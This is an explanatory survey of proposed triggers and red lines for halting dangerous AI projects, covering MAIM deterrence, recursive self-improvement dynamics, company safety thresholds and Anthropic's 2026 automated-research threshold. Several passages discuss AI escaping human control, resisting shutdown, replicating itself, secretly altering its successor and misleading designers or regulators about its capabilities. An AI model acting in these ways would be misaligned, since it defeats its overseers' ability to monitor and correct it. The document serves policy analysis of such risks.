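# Proposed criteria for when an AI project becomes an intolerable threat

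## What a trigger for preventive action is and what it has to do

Governments, AI companies and researchers have spent several years proposing rules for when an AI project has become too dangerous for others to leave alone. Those able to stop a project, such as a company that can end its own training run or a rival state that can attack a data centre, have to decide when to act. If they act too early, they destroy something useful and perhaps start a conflict over a danger that might never have come, but if they act too late, the action no longer works. A *trigger* is a stated condition that settles in advance when to act. Once a project meets it, action to stop or slow that project should follow. A *threshold* is the measured level at which the trigger counts as met, such as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. A trigger becomes a *red line* when its holder announces it beforehand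 to the party whose conduct it should restrain.

Fixing the condition early is also politically useful because it lets people put off their sharp disagreement about whether severe AI risks are close. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a general form of this idea called "if-then commitments", which require certain safeguards to be in place if an AI system turns out to have a certain capability. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away can accept such a rule as readily as someone who expects it next year.

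### Two ways a project becomes intolerable

One fear is that developers lose control of their AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe this as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that do not match human interests. They regard it as the default outcome of building *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) in the near term. ASI refers to systems that substantially surpass humans in every strategically relevant activity. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt, and many researchers put the risk lower than they do.

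The other fear is that the system does exactly what its makers want. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. A promise to use this lead peacefully would do little to reassure other states. They doubt, for example, that an American promise would reassure Russia.

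Whom the evidence can persuade depends on whether the fear is that an AI system will escape control or that its owner will use it to dominate others. A system that escapes control endangers its makers along with everyone else, so signs of that danger give the makers, their government and their rivals the same reason to halt. Signs that a project will give its owner dominance alarm rivals but encourage the owner. Better control techniques do not reduce the fear of dominance and may increase it, because rivals have more to fear from a powerful system that reliably obeys, even though its makers are safer.

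### Who might act, and on what evidence

The developer is the nearest candidate to act on a trigger. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and some have since written rules for halting development. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign, which appealed to governments in 2025, cites OpenAI's rule, which requires the company to halt further development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

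The developer's own government can turn such rules into law, license the most capable systems, demand audits and punish violations. A body set up by treaty could do something similar across borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that keeps building superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort once diplomacy has failed. A rival state could also decide on its own to use sabotage or force.

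The more severe the action, the stronger the evidence it needs. A company that pauses a training run on a false alarm loses some weeks and some money, and can then resume. A regulator that shuts a project down may have to defend the order in court. A state that bombs a data centre because it misread the evidence has attacked another country, possibly one with nuclear weapons. But the actors able to take the most severe action have the least access to evidence. The developer sees its own test results and can take the mildest action, a pause, but has strong commercial reasons not to. A rival state has to rely on whatever its spies and satellites can pick up.

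### Prevention, pre-emption and imminence

Lawyers and strategists distinguish two kinds of early action. *Pre-emptive* action responds to an imminent attack, while *preventive* action responds to a threat that is still developing. The classic test of imminence comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The UN Charter looks stricter still. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute whether that allows even pre-emption. Preventive attack has much less support. When Israel destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council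 unanimously condemned the strike.

AI projects fit this body of law badly. Training a model is not an attack, and a state that builds a superintelligence may have no plan to attack anyone. Yet if the fear of dominance is right, by the time an attack is imminent in Webster's sense, it will be too late for anyone to stop it. So a trigger for stopping an AI project by force has to allow preventive action, for which the law offers the least justification.

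Hendrycks and Khoja try to close this gap by widening what counts as imminent. They expect powerful states to see a rival's sole possession of ASI as an imminent threat to their existence. They argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate form of self-defence. They are answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building ASI as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to shift as security officials grasp the stakes. Until then, a state that sabotages a foreign laboratory will have trouble justifying it. A treaty would make sabotage easier to justify among its parties, who would have accepted the rule beforehand, but not for a state that never signed.

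Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, leave open whether states would go that far and build a framework of the variables that raise or lower the risk of war. They consider that states may be tempted to fight either to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival. There is some precedent, since states have started preventive wars before when they feared a rival's decisive gain in power. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's programme might not be feasible, and it is hard to picture a government going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. This complacency makes war less likely,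 but it also leads states to underestimate the risk of an AI system escaping control.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The central proposal in this debate is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They assume that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would disrupt the rival's project, by means ranging from covert sabotage to physical attack, and because each side expects this, each has a reason to hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after a first strike, but under MAIM a state acts before the superintelligence exists, to make the project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because frontier training needs data centres that are too large and hot to put underground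 easily, and because security at most laboratories is lax. Barnett and Scher worry that such a standoff stays stable only while states can see well into each other's projects and can still sabotage them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that AI offers the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, citing unclear red lines, limited visibility and the difficulty of telling who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have a fair reply on attribution, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur, but the objection about red lines is harder to answer.

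### The tests a trigger must pass

David Abecassis worked that objection out in detail in April 2025, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Drawing on the literature on deterrence, Abecassis listed seven conditions for a threat to work. Four concern the threat and its target: the threatening state must have a credible capability to act and a credible will to do so, the harm must outweigh what the other side stands to gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits at all. The remaining three concern the red line:

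1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.

Abecassis had deterrence between states in mind, but a regulator or a treaty body needs much the same things from a trigger. A rule doesn't protect anyone if a developer can obey it while still creating the danger, or if no inspector can check compliance. The third condition matters most when the aim is restraint, because a state can use a secret trigger to decide when to act, but other states won't hold back because of a trigger they don't know about.

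Abecassis uses Taiwan as a familiar example. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, and the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. An invasion requires such an attack, and an invasion fleet is hard to miss. Fully automated AI research, the red line that Hendrycks has suggested for MAIM, is much less suitable. Abecassis objects that it leaves a very short "breakout" distance, a term from nuclear policy for the gap between permitted activity and the finished weapon. AI systems that write software on their own are an acceptable product, but fairly similar systems might produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Progress towards the line is also gradual. Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last, so a determined state can advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response.

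A trigger set earlier, at the capabilities that would make automated research possible, would also cover ordinary commercial products. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a developer who trains a model to be the best at programming probably also makes it better at AI research, without aiming to.

Monitoring is no easier. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, through further tuning and added software that lets it act as an agent, so test results may be out of date within months. A foreign government has the same problems and must also monitor from a distance.

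Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's answer was that the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a threat tied to a red line presupposes that the threatening state can already tell when a rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with rougher lines, which dialogue and verification would then make more precise. That sequence is plausible, but false alarms are most likely early on, when states are already making threats but their red lines are still rough. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and accept a delay to some of AI's benefits.

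A line that meets all three conditions is still no use if the crossing comes too late for anyone to respond. The further test is one of time:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{verify}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

*T* is the time from the crossing to the point of no return, after which action would fail. Detection, the first term on the left, is the time it takes somebody to notice the crossing. Verification is the further time needed to rule out a false alarm and convince whoever must approve the response. Decision is the time a board, court, cabinet or treaty council needs to choose. Action includes the time before the chosen measure takes effect. If outsiders notice a crossing as soon as it becomes detectable, *T* minus the detection time is the *warning time*, and verification, decision and action must all fit inside it.

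The terms of the inequality depend on who is acting. A developer that runs its own tests may detect a crossing in days and can stop a training run in minutes, while a foreign government watching the same project may need months just to detect the crossing. Verification also takes longer for severe measures, because they need better evidence, so the inequality can hold for a pause and fail for an airstrike. *T* depends on the danger, because time runs out with loss of control when nobody can shut the system down any more, and with dominance when the project's owner can withstand anything its rivals might do.

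The inequality is easier to satisfy if inspectors are on site and decisions are prepared in advance, which shortens the left side, or if the trigger comes earlier, which lengthens the right. But an earlier trigger also stops more projects that would have turned out harmless, on weaker evidence that they were dangerous. How early the trigger must come depends largely on how fast automated research would run, and the two camps disagree about that. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would be too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years.

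### Published lists of red lines

Several groups have published red lines, with varying attention to these tests. An early list came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

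- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

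The other four lines depend on the last one, because they fail the monitoring condition if a system can fool its testers. The five are incomplete as triggers because "unduly" and "substantially" set no threshold, so two inspectors could disagree in good faith about whether a system had crossed a line. The signatories recognised this problem and asked for methods to make the lines measurable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. They also put the burden of proof on developers.

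The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line, but its organisers give examples. Some concern uses of AI, such as delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons or running mass surveillance. Others concern what a system can do, such as replicating itself without authorisation or resisting shutdown after people lose control of it. Only the examples about what a system can do help someone decide whether to stop a project under development. The organisers imagine enforcement through a treaty, national regulators and an independent verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

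Pressure rose again in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories named no red lines, but they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds or what the states would do once they had met.

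Three days later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a group of civil-society organisations urged governments to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. The signatories objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They wanted governments to replace those limits with a common, independently verified threshold, but did not propose a number. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, made a similar demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and also called for investment in hardware verification, so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States. In November, participants in a meeting in Paris committed, in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Shared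 tests of that kind would help with monitoring, whichever limits governments eventually choose.

Five candidates recur across these lists and the debate over MAIM. The first is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of making better AI. The second is autonomous replication, in which a system obtains computing power and keeps copies of itself running without human help. The third is a decisive capability lead, in which one project gets so far ahead that rivals can no longer resist its owner. The fourth is help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, where the danger comes from whoever uses the system, not necessarily its maker. The fifth is computing power, chips and research activity, which outsiders can observe before a dangerous system exists but which are weaker evidence that one is coming.

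## Automated AI research: how the loop works and where the line has been put

The case for treating automated AI research as a red line rests on speed. A system that can do AI research might help its owner build something far more capable before anyone else could respond, even though the system itself isn't a weapon. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This remained a thought experiment for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers it plausible now because AI systems can program, do mathematics and work coherently for long periods, and because companies have started to pursue it deliberately. Conitzer also argues that nobody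 has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out.

### How the loop works

Researchers at an AI company think of a change to how they train a model, write the code, try it on a small model, study the result and decide what to try next. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. When a change succeeds, the next model is more capable, needs less computing power to run, or both. The company then gives research work to the new model. A more capable model finds better improvements, and if it also needs less computing power, the same chips can run more copies of it. Their improvements go into the model after that, and the cycle repeats.

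Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because software improvements feed back fastest. A company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The group giving this warning includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are building the loop.

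Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, illustrate how large the effect could be. They imagine a company that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then makes 10,000 copies. Together, the copies would do as much work as a million researchers who never stop. They assume this would speed up AI development only tenfold, which allows for a lot of duplicated work, failed ideas and queues for computing power. Even so, a decade of development would fit into a year. They don't derive the tenfold figure from anything.

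A company that has just finished training a model has the chips to run an enormous number of copies, because training takes far more computing power than running one copy. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for the models of that time and expected many millions within a few years. But the first system able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. That limit would ease as AI needed less computation to run, and reducing that computation is one of the things an automated research team would be working on.

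### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson measure the returns to research with a number, *r*. Each time the total research done doubles, software efficiency (how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do) doubles *r* times.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce. It also raises the amount of research that the next doubling needs, by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*r*. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in workforce gives the change in waiting time:

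$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. Doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and when *r* is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last.

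| Days needed for each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 300 |
| *r* = 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 74 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. Taken literally, the formula for *r* = 3 gives infinitely many doublings within about twelve weeks, which nobody in the debate expects. Something outside the model would have to limit progress before then.

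In the fading case, software alone would produce a 32-fold gain in ten months, starting from systems that could already do all of AI research. By Eth and Davidson's rough comparison, that is similar to what the best AI systems gain in a year from software, hardware and spending together. A trigger that required proof that *r* exceeds 1 could therefore miss a dangerous project.

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates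 between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

### What might hold it back

Some of the progress attributed to researchers in all these estimates may have come from larger experiments, because computing power grew throughout the period they cover. In a software-only explosion, the number of researchers rises sharply while the chips for their experiments stay the same.

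Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose research effort depends on computing power *K* and labour *L* in the form economists call Cobb–Douglas, with about two thirds of the weight on computing power:

$$\text{research effort} = K^{2/3} L^{1/3}$$

If *K* is fixed, doubling the workforce raises research effort by only about 26%. That cuts the effective return to a third, so *r* would have to exceed 3 before progress accelerated, and their central estimates fall well short. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows for a stricter case, in which labour and computing power are complements, so more of one does little good without more of the other. The available data suggest that a software-only explosion could not happen if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have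 to.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments. They add that researchers can learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also check each experiment for bugs before running it and stop it once the result was clear, or turn to work such as prompting and fine-tuning, which needs few chips. These replies are reasonable, but Eth and Davidson still lower their best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. That range lies on both sides of the critical value, so although they take the explosion seriously, they can't say with confidence that it would happen.

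Training time is another limit, because a long training run can last three months or more and the better model can't be used for research until it is trained. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its runs three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that runs can keep getting shorter indefinitely. Ord proves that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the *generation time*, the time needed to complete the loop once, shrinks towards zero. Ord expects it to stop shrinking before then, so that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a very fast but steady rate, and eventually level off. This is milder than the table's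 second row, though Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

People may also remain necessary for some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that complement one another, so a shortage in one slows the whole. In this model, better AI increases the research each chip supplies and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If that share shrinks slowly, the people doing those tasks limit how fast research can go.

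Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate of the loop's current strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score, and ask how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. A self-sustaining acceleration would need a gain of at least 15% per point. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and think it has been rising. They also expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others. Progress could therefore surge, then stall when the parts AI helps least become the bottleneck, so even a measured acceleration would not show how far the loop will run.

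### Where different groups have put the line

"Recursive self-improvement" is a poor name for a trigger because people use it to mean so many things. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technology ever made, while others reserve it for full automation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid that question with the term "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs designs the next generation and no single system has to rewrite itself.

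Their line is *fully autonomous* AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists. There is a good economic reason to draw it there, since people who perform an essential step slow the loop down, and removing them could speed it up. But a company that wanted to stay behind the line could keep a few people signing off on decisions even if they no longer slowed anything. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct, which is short of full autonomy. An outsider would struggle to find out whether the human direction is a real constraint or a formality.

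The IDAIS line on self-improvement requires explicit human approval and assistance. An inspector could check this against a company's records, and a system that secretly altered its successor would violate it. But the requirement does little to limit the speed of self-improvement, so a government that feared a rival's dominance would not be reassured to learn that the rival's managers had approved every step.

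Another criterion is whether AI could replace the research staff. Eth and Davidson's milestone is a system that can substitute for any remote worker in AI research and development. Cunningham and colleagues add that the AI must match human researchers' technical improvements at equal cost. They also separate *automatability* from automation, because a company might have a system capable of replacing its researchers and keep the researchers anyway. A trigger based on ability therefore comes earlier than one based on use, and a company could meet it with a model it had never used for research.

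The leading companies' safety frameworks combine lines about ability with lines about the pace of progress. In the versions they published in 2025, the thresholds were roughly these:

| Company | What the AI can do | How fast AI progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate in a single year |
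| OpenAI | "High": give every researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": act as a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at comparable cost | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

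A company can test a model for an ability before putting it to work, but it can measure an acceleration only after the acceleration has begun. If OpenAI needed three months at five times the 2024 pace to confirm that it had crossed its pace threshold, it would by then have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The companies' thresholds also differ. A doubled pace would meet Anthropic's condition but fall far short of OpenAI's, while Google DeepMind's uses the word "substantially", which leaves the matter to judgement. The difference already matters, since METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved at about double their earlier rate.

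*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also questions who decides whether the line has been crossed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside bodies had tested its biological and cyber abilities and its tendency to hide what it could do, but nobody outside the company had evaluated self-improvement. The critic also complains that OpenAI never specified which safeguards would satisfy its critical standard, and suggests basing the line on whether a system can write a paper that is accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Such a paper takes a good researcher about two months. This test would be easier to check than "superhuman", though reviewers are inconsistent and a system might write acceptable papers without speeding up frontier research. A system might also pass it soon. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system whose paper passed peer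 review at a workshop of a leading conference, which is an easier test than the conference itself. They mention tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028.

A single line forces all of this into a yes or no. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), carried a column from the *Economic Observer* that proposes five tiers instead:

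1. Ordinary research assistance needs no special limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes its structure must have restricted resources and undergo outside tests.
4. A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not proceed without supervision, and every experiment needs the strictest security and a joint international assessment.

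The column would also separate proposing a change from evaluating it, so that no single system could run the whole cycle. Graded duties suit a gradual process better than a single line does. An inspector would still have to decide what counts as "most of the research", and a company would have the most to gain by disputing a move from the third tier to the fourth.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, is working on the same boundary. In August 2026 it started a project with the Future of Life Institute, backed by a grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). On the project's page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, IST describes a system that improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements.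 This compounding distinguishes it from a single helpful tool. But engineers who use each model to help train the next already have a compounding process, so the definition excludes routine development only if the AI must do the improving largely by itself. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The question about configurations is promising because the same model poses a different risk when it suggests code to an engineer than when it runs experiments overnight with nobody watching. IST expects no single breakthrough moment, and it acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

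### Whether the line comes too late

Hendrycks has argued that other states could detect a recursion and disrupt it by sabotage. Abecassis replied in MIRI's essay on MAIM that responding to the deployment of such systems is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they think would be plenty of time.

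The forecasts give some support to both. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a chance of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That is a matter of months, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but a great deal would happen in them. In the worked example with *r* at 3, software efficiency doubles five times in 74 days, making it 32 times as high. A foreign government that took two months to notice would have two weeks left to verify the finding, choose a response and carry it out before the fifth doubling. With *r* at 0.7, it would have eight months. No government could count on knowing which case it faced. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the underlying equation.

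Hendrycks and Khoja also measure the wrong interval for their purpose. They count the time until superintelligence exists, but the time for action runs out earlier, once the leading project can withstand sabotage or its AI has escaped control. Elsewhere in the essay they write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after undertaking machine-speed AI research". If so, some of the months they are relying on may come too late for action. Sabotage may not add many more because, as Abecassis points out, a developer can resume from the last good copy of a damaged model.

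Their fallback is that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the inspections that MAIM would bring could support earlier lines with wider margins. This concedes a good deal to Abecassis, who wants earlier lines from the start. The remaining disagreement is whether threats over the late line can produce the inspections in time. Eth and Davidson suggest something in between, with companies committing not to let AI speed up software progress beyond a set multiple, perhaps five times the recent pace, unless they had strong security, safeguards against AI tampering with its successors, and outside approval for major decisions. Companies would also watch for signs that they were coming within a margin of the limit. This looks workable for a developer, which can see its own figures, but a rival state would first need access to them.

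### The traces a crossing would leave

The clearest evidence would come from inside the company, where AI systems would produce a growing share of the research and each new model would need less computing power to match the one before. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. A falling generation time would show that the loop was getting shorter, which a rising share of AI-written code does not show.

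A company that replaced researchers with AIs would also devote more of its computing power to running them, and its progress would depend less on how many people it hired. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running them, but found no public data.

Outsiders might see little sign that a project had crossed the line. A software explosion needs no new chips or buildings, so a data centre could look the same in satellite images before and after. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover that use inadequately or don't specify what companies must report. Even an invited evaluator can face limits. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful for its estimate, on the grounds that it might help competitors. A foreign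 government without inspectors or spies inside the company might not find out until the company released a surprisingly capable model, and by then the systems that built it could have been working for months.

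## What happened when an automated-research threshold was reached in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that AI progress at the company had reached one of these lines, its threshold for automated research. By then, METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company trying to measure how much that progress had sped up.

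### The rule

The threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy is progress at about twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. The speed condition is more demanding than the 2025 version, which used the average rate from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If a capability index had risen by 10 points a year on average, but by 15 points a year during its fastest sustained stretch, the 2025 version would require 20 points a year and the 2026 version 30. The condition about cause is much less demanding, because "plausibly" means that nobody has to prove AI caused the acceleration. This suits an early trigger, since proof might take too long.

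Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in 2026, the same year it met the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among the changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. More generally, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the line or find some other way to ignore the crossing. An if-then commitment does little to constrain a developer that can edit the condition as the moment approaches, though in this case Anthropic met the threshold even after the edit.

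### From a staff survey to a count of code

Anthropic's February risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research and development in any field. The evidence for this was thin. Models scored so close to the maximum on the company's tests of AI research ability that the results no longer distinguished them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

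In its original review, published in May, METR concluded that this evidence did not support the claim. The survey had only sixteen respondents, so each answer counted for about 6% of the total. The evaluators also objected to the survey's framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the survey alone. They accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including their own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

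One of their criticisms anticipated what happened later in the year. Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. A company's staff can honestly say that a model couldn't replace a colleague, even if the company is developing models much faster than before.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implied for a researcher's total output, since coding is only part of the job. If each line was as good and as concise as before, every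 standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Even if Kwa is right, the company's progress may not have doubled. Under Ho and Whitfill's formula, doubling labour while computing power for experiments stays fixed increases research effort by only about 26%.

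### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August risk report described models that existed on 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the risk report's main public findings on automation: Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI assistance had made the company's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

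METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the version's data on one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

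Both descriptions fit the same estimate, because no measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The company's choice of words therefore determined what the public concluded about the threshold. Anyone who read "not yet" in August would have assumed that Anthropic was still below it, whereas "roughly two, and we may be over" would have led readers to ask what the company planned to do.

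METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come while the danger is still low, so that there is time to act.

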